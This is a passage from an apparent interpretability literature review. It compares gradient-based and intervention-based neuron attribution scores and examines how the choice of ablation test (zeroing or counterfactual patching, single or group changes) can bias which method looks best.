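| Arora, Acharya and colleagues | Edges, components, neurons | Counterfactual | CPR and compactness | The four benchmark models, but Llama only for neurons | Matryoshka attribution on CPR |

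Only the agreement experiment and the neuron part of the Matryoshka study compare methods on MLP neurons alone, and both use Llama 3.1 8B. The audit covers neurons in more model families but mixes them with other rows. Li and Subramani tested specificity at the neuron level in three families, but used two gradient scores and no intervention score. So no study yet compares gradient and intervention rankings for neurons across several families and also measures damage to other tasks.

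### Does the test favour some scores?

Nearly all of these comparisons use some form of ablation to decide which ranking is best. This could favour scores that resemble the ablation used in the test. In the benchmark, attribution patching did much better with counterfactual references than with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark replaces activations with counterfactual ones.

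The four invented neurons from earlier show how the choice of ablation can reverse a result. Gradient times activation picks G and D, which have the same activation on both prompts, while attribution patching picks T and S, which are inactive on the counterfactual prompt.

| Neurons selected | Drop when set to zero | Drop when set to counterfactual values |
|---|---|---|
| G and D | 3.2 | 0 |
| T and S | 2.5 | 2.5 |

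A researcher who tests by zeroing would prefer gradient times activation, and one who tests by patching would prefer attribution patching.

Results also depend on whether the test changes units separately or together. Exact patching lost the benchmark badly in Qwen, where the test replaced thousands of edges at once but exact patching had measured them one at a time. Ablation tests therefore don't simply favour scores that approximate ablation. In Dhawan's fruit-fly model, the test changed one connection at a time, and attribution patching beat integrated gradients. Scores that account for many units changing together, such as integrated gradients along a shared path or a learned mask, are therefore likely to look better in group tests than in individual ones.

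Ablating neurons individually may be too noisy to serve as a standard. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) measured how ablating single neurons changed the loss on the written reasoning of a model with 250,880 MLP neurons. The median effect was 0.000024, about a quarter of the change that rounding-sized disturbances produced. Neuron rankings from two halves of the data were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06.

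This result describes typical neurons, but a few have effects that are easy to measure. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by scaling the activation of one neuron in layer 23. Individual ablation can therefore confirm that a neuron near the top of a ranking matters, but it can't reliably rank the hundreds of thousands below.
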